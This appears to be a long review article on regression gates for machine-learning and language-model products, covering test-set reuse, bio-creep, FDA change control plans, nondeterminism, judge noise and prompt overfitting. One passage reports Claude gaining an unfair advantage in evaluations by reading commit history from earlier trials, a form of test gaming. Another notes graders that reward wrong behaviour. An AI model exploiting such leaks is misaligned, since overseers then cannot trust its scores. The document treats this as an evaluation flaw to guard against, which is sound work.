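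They tried the method on eight successive versions of a program that detects emotions in text, a team's entry in a 2019 competition with 5,509 test items. To estimate accuracy within two percentage points at 0.998 reliability, the basic formula would have needed about 44,000 examples if results were hidden and 58,000 if they were visible. Because the versions disagreed on no more than 10% of items, the 5,509 were enough for hidden results, and for visible results if the tolerance was loosened slightly to 2.2 points. The last version did best on the developers' own scores, but the gate kept the one before it, in line with the test scores.

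### Hiding results and retiring test sets

The protection that needs the fewest examples is hiding the results from developers. In one mode, Renggli and colleagues' tool accepts every change and emails the real verdict to an address that the developers can't read. This cuts the number of examples required at one-point accuracy from 156,955 to 63,381. But blocking a change would reveal the result to the developer who made it, so in this mode the test can only advise whoever receives the email.

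A compromise is to show developers the results but replace the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then they have seen only failures, so only one sequence of results is possible at each step, and the team needs no more examples than if the results were hidden. This works well when passes are rare, for example when a model must gain ten points to be accepted. A regression gate passes most changes, so the team would instead replace the set as soon as it blocks a change. The shop's gate blocks 12% of harmless changes, so it would use up a suite about every eight releases even if every change were harmless.

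A less wasteful rule is to retire the suite after its third block or its 32nd release, whichever comes first. By similar counting, this cuts the number of possible models from about four billion to 5,488, and the number of examples needed for five-point accuracy from 6,279 to about 3,560.

Any such rule requires keeping count of how often the team has used a test set. Renggli and colleagues' tool does this and raises an alarm when the limit is reached. The team then supplies a new set and gives the old one to the developers, who can study it and tune on it freely. Retiring whole sets on a schedule also eases the conflict between freezing a suite and keeping it current. The suite stays fixed between replacements, and running the current version on both the old and the new set shows how much of any change in score comes from the new tasks. The expensive part is writing those tasks.

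More detailed feedback uses up a test set faster. If the gate reports the score to the nearest whole percentage point, there are 101 possible reports instead of two (pass or fail), and 32 releases at five-point accuracy need about 31,400 examples instead of 6,279. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) describes ease.ml/meter, a tool that gives an intermediate level of detail. Developers can see the validation set, but the test set is hidden and encrypted. After each submission, the tool reports which of five bands the gap between the two scores falls into. A wide gap is a warning that the developers have overfitted the validation set.

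Measuring ten models to within one point with 99% reliability takes 108,000 test examples this way, compared with 380,000 if every model gets a fresh set. Reporting only the widest gap so far reduces the number to 66,000. If the developers' choices did not depend on the reports, 38,000 would be enough.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Two other methods control what developers learn from each answer. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes the reusable holdout, which compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden data (the holdout). If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, which the developer already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. It gives a fixed number of such answers, then stops answering.

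Developers can therefore ask many questions as long as they rarely overfit. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows with the square of the holdout's size. But its guarantees are hard to use on small suites because they require either very large test sets or a lot of noise.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It reports a new score only if that score beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a one-point margin on a 100-point scale, the reported score can rise at most 100 times, so nearly all reports are repeats and the number of possible report histories stays manageable. After k submissions on n examples, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard the error can grow as √(k/n), much faster in k.

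Their practical version computes the margin from the data, as one standard error of the difference between the two entries. It showed only a small bias under the random-answers attack. They also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 entries from 200 teams, and the rankings hardly changed, but little overfitting had occurred there to begin with. They suggest that developers who only check whether a new model is well above their previous best are in effect running the Ladder, which would explain why reusing a test set is sometimes harmless.

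How much test data a shared gate needs depends on whether the teams using it share feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data the Ladder needs grow in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. Hubis and colleagues find that splitting ten submissions between two developers lowers the requirement, in one setup from 100,000 examples to 71,000. Two developers who don't talk each see only half the feedback, while an entrant with several accounts sees all of it. Engineers in the same company usually do talk, so a shared gate should count everyone's submissions together.

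### Gradual deterioration

None of these methods helps if the rule itself permits a decline. Suppose the gate compares each release with the previous one and tolerates a drop of one point. Ten releases that each lose 0.8 points would take the assistant from 92% to 84%, and all ten could pass. A larger suite would not help, because each true drop is within the tolerance.

A trial may show that a new drug is not much worse than the current one, and the next trial then uses the new drug as its standard. After several rounds, the approved drug can be clearly worse than the original. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software. A change was acceptable if neither sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software detects)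 nor specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) fell by more than 0.05 and at least one improved.

One of the policies compared kept the first version forever, and another approved every change. Two others tested each change at the 5% significance level, one against the latest approved version and the other against the first. The strictest policies required each change to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. One of these also limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps.

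In the main experiment, each proposed model was 0.025 worse than the approved one on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. The simulation ran for 200 time steps, with 50 repetitions. The tests used newly collected patient data, so overfitting to a reused test set did not cause the decline.

The table shows sensitivity in this experiment and in two others with almost the same specificity. In the second, the proposed models improved for 15 steps, then alternately got worse and better for ten steps at a time. In the third, every proposal was four points better than the approved version.

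| Policy | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: final sensitivity | Rapid improvement: average sensitivity over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | Model becomes uninformative | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

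Under steady decline, comparing with the latest version lost about seven points on both measures, while comparing with all approved versions lost about one. Comparing with the first version did as well as comparing with all approved versions in that case, but it did the worst of the policies that test changes when quality went up and down. The first version was weak in that experiment, so a model could lose most of the later gains and still look acceptable beside it.

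The strict policy slows improvement. When improvement was rapid, every policy that allowed updates ended at about 80%, but the strict one took longer to get there and averaged almost two points lower over the run than the latest-version policy. Approving everything did best because every proposal was good. A strict gate is therefore worth the delay only if a fair number of proposed changes are harmful.

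Feng and colleagues designed the declining sequence to cause bio-creep, so these results show that it can happen but not how often it does. They add that their two strictest policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years while an automatic policy handles the changes in between.

When a suite is noisy, comparing each release with the best score on record is not equivalent to the strict policy, because the best score is partly luck. If ten releases of the support assistant all have a true pass rate of 92%, the highest of their ten scores will be about 95% on average. A gate that tolerates a one-point drop from 95% would block roughly four in five harmless changes. Rerunning the old versions alongside the candidate avoids this, because a version that scored high by luck last time is no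 more likely than the others to do so again.

### Approving more good changes from a reused test set

Protection against overfitting can be so strict that hardly any change passes. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), starts from the same tree of possible histories as Renggli and colleagues. With 15 changes, the tree has 32,767 possible tests. Dividing a 10% error allowance equally among them leaves about three in a million for each, so a change needs overwhelming evidence to be approved.

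Most of that allowance goes to histories that never happen. Feng and colleagues recycle some of it by moving a change's share to later tests when the change passes. They save more by accounting for the correlation between the errors of successive model versions, which make similar predictions. In the most powerful variant, the developer writes an update plan in advance, and the test becomes less strict the more closely the actual changes follow it.

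They checked that these methods still prevent overfitting by simulating a developer who tries to exploit a test set of 100 observations over 50 changes. The first model was already the best possible, so every approval was a mistake. Testing each change at the 10% level without correction led to at least one inferior change being approved 75% of the time. By the end, the reported gain in the model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was at least 0.02, but its AUC had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. The corrected methods kept the chance of any mistaken approval to 10%.

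In a second simulation, a well-meaning developer kept retraining the model on new data, with 800 test observations and 15 tests. The equal split approved about two changes on average. Recycling raised that to 4.5, allowing for correlation raised it to 5, and the advance plan raised it to 5.5. The final AUC was 0.80 with the advance plan and 0.75 with the equal split. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care records, where the task was to predict dangerous drops in blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. The gaps were smaller there because the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

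The advance plan is the easiest of these ideas for a product team to copy. An engineer who is moving to a new model in four planned steps can write the steps down first, which leaves less freedom to adapt them to the suite. It is less certain that the team would see the same gain, because these experiments used small statistical models rather than language models.

### The FDA's change control plans

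Makers of medical devices already work under formal rules for this problem. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A change control plan describes future changes to an AI-enabled device, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their risks. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again for each one.

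Under the December 2024 version of the guidance, the plan should define acceptance criteria for each change in advance, so the manufacturer can't choose the threshold after seeing the score. The plan should also take account of the device's intended patients, including their race, ethnicity, sex, age and severity of disease. The device's labelling should describe the data behind each change, including the test data where relevant. These are recommendations, but once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer has to follow it. A change that misses its performance criteria can count as a deviation from the plan, and a significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application.

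The law also limits one form of gradual deterioration. Many devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A modified version can become the basis for comparison only after the FDA clears it in a later application. A software team could do something similar by keeping its baseline fixed until a person has reviewed the accumulated changes.

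### Where language-model products break the assumptions

All the guarantees about test-set size assume that the examples are independent draws from one stable population. Engineers wrote the support assistant's tasks rather than sampling them at random, and if they follow Anthropic's advice, they add a new task after every production incident, which fills the suite with cases the assistant once failed. The score can still show whether an edit broke something, but no formula can convert it into a success rate for customers.

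Customers' requests also change. A shop gets more questions about late deliveries in December and more about returns in January, so one prompt may be better than another in one month and worse in the next. Feng and colleagues' 2019 simulations included a case in which the ranking of models changed over time. Even the strict policy did worse there than never changing the model, with a final sensitivity of 63% compared with 77%, because it approved changes that looked better only at certain moments.

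The 2^H argument also requires that developers see only a pass or a fail, a condition few teams meet. In the insurer's gate, the reviewer sees which check failed and which line of the log caused it. If the support assistant's gate reports the result of all 200 tasks, there are 2^200 possible reports after a single release. Adding tasks does not help, because each new task doubles the number of possible reports, and the bound on the error stays at least about 59 points however large the suite is. Engineers need these details to fix what they broke, so it is practical to keep one open suite for debugging and a second, hidden suite that reports only a pass or a fail and runs less often.

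Comparing a candidate with every approved version assumes that the old versions still run. If a team rents its model from another company, that company may withdraw it. The team can keep the old version's answers to the old tasks, but it can't get that version's answers to new tasks. Replacing the judge model causes a similar problem because old and new scores then come from different graders. The team has to regrade the stored answers with the new judge before comparing scores.

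Renggli and colleagues' tool does not detect changes in the population. They suggest monitoring for such changes by keeping the model fixed and testing it on new test sets over time. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) still lists this as unfinished work. A product team can do a rough version by running an assistant it has not changed every month on both the old suite and a fresh sample of customers' requests. If only the score on the fresh requests falls, the customers have probably changed. If both scores fall, a change in the underlying model or the grader is more likely.

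## Experiments on noise and on detecting planted regressions

The calculations so far assume a given pass rate for an assistant and independent trials. Experiments on real models show how large the random variation is and where it comes from. A smaller group of experiments tests the gates themselves by deliberately damaging a system and checking whether the gate blocks it.

### Different answers to the same question

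A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing the next word based on probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the model should always choose the most likely word, so the same input should give the same output. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* on five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the random seed and ran eight sets of 100 to 282 multiple-choice questions ten times each. On some sets, the best of the ten runs scored 5 to 15 points higher than the worst.

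The amount of variation depended on the task. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 99.6% of questions about whether a path returns to its start, but to only half of 100 college mathematics questions. Its median score on the mathematics was 69%. It got 44 questions right in every run and 88 right in at least one, so the other 44 could go either way. (The gap of "up to 70%" in the paper's abstract compares these two kinds of count for the least stable model, so it is not a difference between two actual scores.)

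Those figures are enough to estimate how often a gate would block a change that has no effect. If each of the 44 unstable questions independently has a 57% chance of success, the standard deviation of one run is about 3.3 points. The best of ten runs would then score about ten points higher than the worst, in line with what Atil and colleagues saw on their less stable sets. A gate that allows a drop of at most two points from the previous run would block about 30% of changes that have no effect.

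*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes three runs with the same setup in which GPT-5, whose temperature users cannot set, wrote test cases for 43 requirements. The success rate was close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements. A gate on the overall rate would rarely block such reruns, but a gate that compared each requirement with its earlier result could block a rerun over any of those ten.

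The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2025 analysis in which the company Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of this variation to server load. A provider's servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the servers are. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and a different order gives a slightly different total because computers round as they go. When two candidate words are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then diverge. Consistent with this explanation, Atil and colleagues got identical results from Llama-3-8B when they ran it on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations.

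Thinking Machines Lab also released code that makes the arithmetic independent of batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page from Morph, which sells code-editing models, reports second-hand that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs without this code and a 100% match with it, at an overhead of about 34%.

The fix makes failures reproducible and so easier to debug, but it does less to reduce the false-block rate. Changing one harmless word in a prompt changes the input, so the results on borderline questions can change even on a deterministic server. The old version might score 69% every time and the new one 65% every time, and rerunning them would not show that the difference was due to chance.

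### Timeouts, leftover files and judge models

Some noise comes from the infrastructure that runs the trials. Anthropic warns that leftover files or a shortage of memory can make many trials fail together, so the trials are not independent. Leftover files can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the commit history from earlier trials.

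In most runs of Maiorano's experiments, GPT-4.1 answered 95% of questions within about three to four seconds, but in a few isolated runs this took 32 or 33 seconds. Maiorano attributes the delays to connection timeouts at the cloud provider. The gate for Maiorano's marketing assistant requires 95% of responses within 15 seconds. Four timeouts in a run of 60 questions would break that rule, regardless of what the engineer had changed.

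The same experiments give a rough idea of judge noise, although Maiorano does not analyse them this way. A judge model scored how closely each answer kept to the documents it drew on. Each configuration ran on the same 60 questions under three schemes for weighting the final result, which should not affect this score. One GPT-4.1-mini configuration scored 0.67, 0.59 and 0.59. If the first run had been the baseline, a gate that allowed a drop of 0.05 would have blocked the other two. The model wrote new answers each time, so the difference combines variation in the answers with variation in the judge. Having the judge score one stored set of answers several times would separate the two.

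A judge's errors can also shift the whole score. Suppose the shop's support assistant has a true pass rate of 92%, and the judge wrongly fails 5% of successes and wrongly passes 5% of failures. The measured pass rate is then 0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.05, or 87.8%, and a 90% gate on 200 tasks would block about 80% of harmless changes. The threshold therefore has to account for the judge's errors as well as the assistant's true pass rate. Anthropic advises giving the judge a separate rubric for each quality and letting it answer "Unknown" when it has too little information.

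### What changed the CORE-Bench score

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (December 2025), by the benchmark's team, attributes Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench to two changes. Switching from the team's standard scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it) to Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78% under the same grading. Fixing errors in nine tasks then raised it to 95%.

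The choice of scaffold would have reversed a gate's decision on the upgrade from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5. On the standard scaffold, Opus 4.1 scored 51% and Opus 4.5 scored nine points lower, so a gate would have blocked the upgrade. In Claude Code, Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower than it had on the standard scaffold, and Opus 4.5 scored more than 30 points higher than Opus 4.1. The scores are consistent with a set of 45 tasks, so the nine-point loss is only four tasks and may be partly luck, but a gain of more than 30 points is far too large to be luck. A gate should therefore run a model in the scaffold that customers will use. When a new model fails, the scaffold may need changing.

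Some of the grading errors came from how the team set the accepted answers. It ran each task three times by hand and accepted anything within a range calculated from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so even a rounding difference counted as a failure. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the graders rejected answers based on valid readings of them. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks after checking them by hand, and removed a ninth task because its dataset had disappeared from the web.

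A gate set at 80% would have blocked the 78% version. Rerunning the suite would not have helped, because a faulty grader can give the same wrong verdict every time. Such errors also penalize better candidates the most. The best agents scored about 20% when the team built the benchmark, and many of the faults appeared only later, when stronger agents found correct methods that nobody had anticipated.

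Graders can also reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic describes tasks from the evaluation group METR that asked models to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction therefore scored lower than models that ignored it. The benchmark TauBench counted empty responses as successes. A team that reads only the failed trials will miss such false passes, so it also needs to check a sample of the passes.

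### Removing a support assistant's safety rules

Maiorano tested a gate by deliberately damaging the prompt of an assistant built on GPT-4.1. The assistant sorts support tickets into queues and must follow a policy that includes never asking for a password. One damaged version of the prompt lacked key safety rules, and another changed how the assistant chose queues. Each version ran on 60 customer-support tickets and 60 IT tickets, and the gate compared the results with a baseline.

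| Tickets | Change to the prompt | Policy score | Correct queue | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Safety rules removed | 96.7% → 0% | 28.3% → 35.0% | Blocked |
| Customer support | Queue choice shifted | 96.7% → 88.3% | 28.3% → 35.0% | Blocked |
| IT | Safety rules removed | 93.3% → 0% | 38.3% → 40.0% | Blocked |
| IT | Queue choice shifted | 93.3% → 91.5% | 38.3% → 37.3% | Blocked |

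Without its safety rules, the assistant broke the policy on every ticket. A suite much smaller than 60 would have detected this, since the baseline would be very unlikely to fail three tickets out of three. The second-to-last column shows that the assistant chose the right queue more often after losing its safety rules, so a gate on accuracy alone would have let the change through.

The last row is much weaker evidence. A score of 91.5% fits 54 passes out of 59, which suggests that one result was missing and that five tickets failed the policy check instead of four. If only one ticket's result changed, chance alone would make that change a pass to a fail half the time. Maiorano also ran an undamaged prompt on three samples of 200 IT tickets, and its policy score varied between 94.0% and 96.5%. That 2.5-point spread is larger than the 1.8-point drop that accompanied the block. The blocked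 prompt had in fact been altered, but we can't tell from these results whether the alteration or noise caused the drop.

The shifted prompt had a larger effect on the customer-support tickets, where the number that broke the policy rose by five. If five tickets got worse and none got better, chance alone would produce a split that bad one time in 32. If six got worse and one got better, the probability would be one in 16.

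Maiorano does not state the numerical thresholds or report how often the gate blocks an unchanged prompt. If each of 60 tickets had the same 93.3% chance of passing, a rule that blocks on any fall in the policy score could block an unchanged prompt about four times in ten. A rule that blocks on any violation would have blocked even the baseline, which broke the policy on two customer-support tickets and four IT tickets. Running the unchanged prompt twenty times would have shown whether the gate was detecting damage or blocking nearly everything.

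### Repeated and sequential trials of agents

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay experiment compared ways of testing simple shopping, customer-support and programming agents. It repeated each method 25 times on ten combinations of model and agent. A fixed test of 100 trials cost $0.287 on average, and a sequential test took 22 trials and cost $0.064. Each test cost less than a dollar because the trials were short.

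Bhardwaj planted no regression, and every agent passed every trial, so there was no fall in the pass rate to detect. The detection rate of 0% that the paper gives for both of these methods was therefore the correct result. A third method, which compares "fingerprints" of the agent's behaviour, such as its response patterns and sequence of steps, has a detection rate of 86%. This is how often the method found some change in behaviour. If those changes were harmless, a gate that blocked on them would have had a false-block rate of 86%.

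The saving in trials also depends on the perfect scores. With no failures, the sequential test stopped at the same point every time. An agent with a true pass rate of 90% would pass 22 times in a row just under 10% of the time, which matches the false-pass rate Bhardwaj allowed. The saving is smaller for an agent that sometimes fails. In Bhardwaj's worked example, an agent with a 90% pass rate needs about 52 trials instead of 109.

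The cheapest version of the tool analyses recordings of earlier runs instead of running new trials. These recordings can't show how a new prompt will behave, so, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, testing a new version still requires live runs. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation when the paper appeared.

### Replaying recorded steps

Recordings are more useful when the change is in the code around the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision in an agent's run. A developer can replay the run, taking some steps from the recording and executing others with new code. In one of the paper's six example failures, a user asks for about $1,000 worth of shares, and the agent orders 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test runs the new version of the ordering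 tool on the recorded order to check whether a new limit blocks the trade.

The replays gave identical results in all 20 repetitions. Chawla and Koul say this was partly guaranteed by the setup, which used simulated responses instead of a real language model. For all six failures, the tests rejected the original code and accepted both the repaired version and a harmless edit to it. A cruder method that took every step from the recording could not tell these versions apart, because it never ran the repaired tool.

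Chawla and Koul then used mutation testing, which plants small faults to see how many a test suite detects. They made 192 altered versions of the six repaired tools, for example by changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". The replay tests detected 51. They missed 31 that changed details the tests were designed to ignore, such as a status label. The remaining 110 made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have detected them. None of the undetected faults allowed the original unsafe action, but each recording tests a safeguard on only one input.

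Replay removes noise by holding the model's behaviour fixed, so it is unsuitable for testing a change to that behaviour. In the insurer's case, the shortened instruction file made the coding agent log a customer's phone number. A replay of the agent's earlier, safe answers would have passed. To catch the leak, the team has to run the model on the new instructions, which reintroduces the noise.

### Testing by slice

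Testing by slice, unlike replay, runs the model live. Ma, Yang and Kästner, who studied prompts for detecting toxic text, argued that a single failed task is too little evidence about a language model and an overall score is too coarse, so teams should look for regressions in slices, or groups of related tasks. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) builds on this argument and forms the groups automatically from how an agent worked on each task, for instance how it moved between exploring code, editing it and testing it.

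Muse and colleagues applied it to real changes in a coding agent, using the 500 software-repair tasks of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified:

| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Prompt: new submission instructions | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
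| Prompt: new command format | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the four changes raised the overall score, but all four made some slices worse. A gate that blocked on any decline in a slice would have rejected all of them, including a prompt revision that gained almost 25 points.

Many of those declines may be due to chance. The slices contain between 5 and 19 tasks, and one extra failure is enough to label a slice as worse. The method also groups tasks by whether the baseline solved them. A slice in which the baseline solved every task can only stay level or decline, so if the baseline solved one of them by luck, a rerun of the same agent could look like a regression. Muse and colleagues set the temperature to zero to limit randomness, but do not report how many slices get worse when nothing changes.

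Slices can also reduce the work of finding a regression. The method runs a few tasks from each slice and predicts which slices have got worse, so engineers can inspect those first. With one task per slice, or about a tenth of the suite, its ranking was 8 to 34% better than a random order. With four tasks per slice it was 37 to 46% better, but that takes about 40% of the suite. Muse and colleagues measured this on sets in which half the slices had got worse. In the upgrade from Sonnet to Opus, only 7 of 52 slices got worse, and the ranking would be less reliable in such a case. The method is therefore better suited to advising an engineer than to blocking a release.

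### Planted faults and natural ones

The person who plants a fault chooses its size and often knows which check should catch it. Chawla and Koul wrote their failures, repairs and tests together, and they say their perfect result confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how well it detects faults in general. Maiorano's gate blocked all four damaged versions. Even if those four were a random sample of harmful changes, a gate that catches only 47% of harmful changes would block all four 5% of the time.

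Mutation testing assumes that a suite able to detect small, simple faults will also detect complicated ones. Researchers have found good support for this in ordinary code, but Bhardwaj notes that nobody has tested it at scale for changes to an agent's prompts and tools.

Natural regressions can come from edits that look harmless. The coding agent's new submission instructions mainly renamed a command and clarified when to use it, but the agent then solved 29 fewer of the 500 tasks. Each version ran only once, but the drop of 5.8 percentage points is well above the rerun noise that Bjarnason and colleagues found on the same benchmark.

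In another example from Maiorano's data, a revised prompt for the ticket assistant added policy reminders and tighter output-format rules. Across three runs of 200 customer-support tickets, the number of responses that complied with the policy fell from 584 to 534. On IT tickets, it fell from 574 to 525. The drop on customer-support tickets is as large as the one from the deliberately shifted prompt, but Maiorano discusses only the revision's effects on speed and routing.

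Planted faults also can't show how common natural faults are, which affects how seriously an engineer should take a blocked release. The shop's gate blocks 12% of harmless changes and catches 77% of those that lower the pass rate to 88%. If one change in ten is harmful in this way, about 42% of blocked changes are harmful. If one in a hundred is, about 6% of blocked changes are harmful, and an engineer who assumes that a failed run is noise will usually be right.

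## Studies of people and models optimising against a fixed suite

When a gate blocks a change, the engineer usually tries another version, so over time the suite helps shape the product. The engineer can write several versions and keep the one that scores best, or read the failed tasks and edit the prompt until they pass. The model can also be exposed to the suite's contents, through training or because a coding agent can see the tests it has to pass. Researchers have studied all of these forms of tuning, and the damage they measured ranges from barely detectable to complete.

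### Keeping the best of several versions

Suppose an engineer writes ten versions of the support assistant's prompt, all with a true pass rate of 92%, and runs each once on the 200 tasks. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which here is about three points. The top version therefore scores about 95%. Choosing it doesn't make the assistant worse, but the recorded score is too high. If all ten versions have a true pass rate of 88%, the top score averages about 91.5% and will usually pass the 90% gate.

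Real candidates differ in quality, so choosing the highest score also selects for some real improvement. If the ten true rates have a standard deviation of two points, the winner's score is about 4.3 points above the average candidate's true rate, and slightly more than half of that lead is real. The engineer should ship the winner, but shouldn't trust its score until the winner has run on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

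A public dispute in 2025 concerned how much this matters on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many unreleased models there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work for the competing developer Cohere, also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

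Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the margins of error on those two scores overlap. They do, so the difference may well be luck, but a company that can publish the higher of two scores is exploiting luck. Arena's objection to the claimed size of the effect was stronger. The paper's simulation gave a gain of about 100 points from ten versions (another passage gives 50 points from 20), and Arena said this depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. Arena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

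A release suite gets no new votes to correct its scores. If the winning prompt happens to suit the suite's 200 tasks, its score will stay inflated on later runs until someone writes new tasks.

### Years of reuse on ImageNet and Kaggle

The best-known studies of long-term reuse are reassuring. Researchers tuned image classifiers for almost a decade on the same 50,000 test photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) gathered 10,000 new photographs from the same website as the originals and paid workers to select them by the original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. It was 3 to 15 points lower on a new version of CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images.

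Those drops look like overfitting, but the new images might also have been harder. With 10,000 images, sampling luck explains only about one point. Recht and colleagues tested the two explanations by comparing models from across the decade. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old images, so they should have lost the most accuracy if tuning caused the drop. Instead, the more accurate models tended to lose less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method that predates modern neural networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The rankings hardly changed on either benchmark.

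The difficulty of the photographs strongly affected accuracy. When Recht and colleagues chose the photographs that workers most often matched to the label, accuracy was two points higher than on the original test set instead of 12 points lower. Small choices in how to select test cases had therefore moved average accuracy by 14 points. The study can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new photographs by the same amount, but it does rule out the more worrying kind, in which scores on the old test keep rising while real progress stops.

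A product team can use the same method. If its support assistant scores 92% on the old suite and 84% on a fresh one, the team can't tell from those two scores alone whether the assistant overfit or the new tasks are harder. Running several earlier versions on both suites can help. If the most heavily tuned versions lose the most, overfitting is the likelier cause.

Kaggle usually splits each competition's test set at random, which avoids the problem of one part being harder than the other. The public leaderboard uses one part, and the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, most of the average gaps were within two points and were about as likely to favour the private score as the public one. The four of these with the most entries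 drew up to 35,000 each, and even among the top tenth of entries the gap was only about one point. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

Five of the 34 had larger gaps. One had a split that wasn't properly random. The others had very little test data: one had only 90 public examples, two had private sets of 100 and 209, and one had about 4,000 recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these as outliers and suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting. The shop's 200-task suite is far below that minimum. Small test sets produce large gaps by chance as well as through overfitting, so the outliers don't show that a small suite overfits badly. But the reassuring results come mostly from far larger test sets, so a team with 200 tasks can't rely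 on them.

The results are mild partly because many of the models people try are alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. A second model that succeeds on nearly the same images as the first adds little chance of a lucky score. The same holds for prompts. If the ten support prompts pass and fail mostly the same tasks, so that their scores have a correlation of 0.75, picking the best inflates the score by about 1.5 points instead of three.

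### Editing a prompt until the tasks pass

An engineer who can read the failed tasks can tailor the prompt to them as well as pick a version that passes by luck. Suppose one task concerns a customer returning headphones in opened packaging. Adding "accept opened headphones within 14 days" to the prompt makes that task pass but doesn't help a customer returning a kettle. *TextReg* (2026) describes this as the usual way prompts overfit, growing longer and filling up with narrow instructions that fit particular examples.

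Prompt optimisers automate the process, typically by having a language model propose new wording and keeping the versions that score well. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the examples used for tuning and 5.2 points on held-out examples, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over to examples the optimiser had never used. More of the gain carried over on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (2.6 of 2.9 points), than on the other benchmarks (8.9 of 15.0 points on average). Three of the 12 prompts that improved on the tuning examples did worse on the held-out ones, each by a single example.

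Other experiments found a similar pattern:

- *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tuned an agent on 24 tasks and tested it on 500 tasks about other topics. The average reward on the new tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781. This was less than the gain on the 24, and the paper blames selection on a small sample with a noisy judge.
- In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), scores on a small sample predicted held-out scores only weakly, with a median correlation of 0.20. The chosen prompt still beat the average candidate on unseen questions by a median of 1.7 points.
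- *GAAPO* (2025) found that the gap depended on which model wrote the prompts. It was about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 in one case and close to zero for OpenAI's o1.

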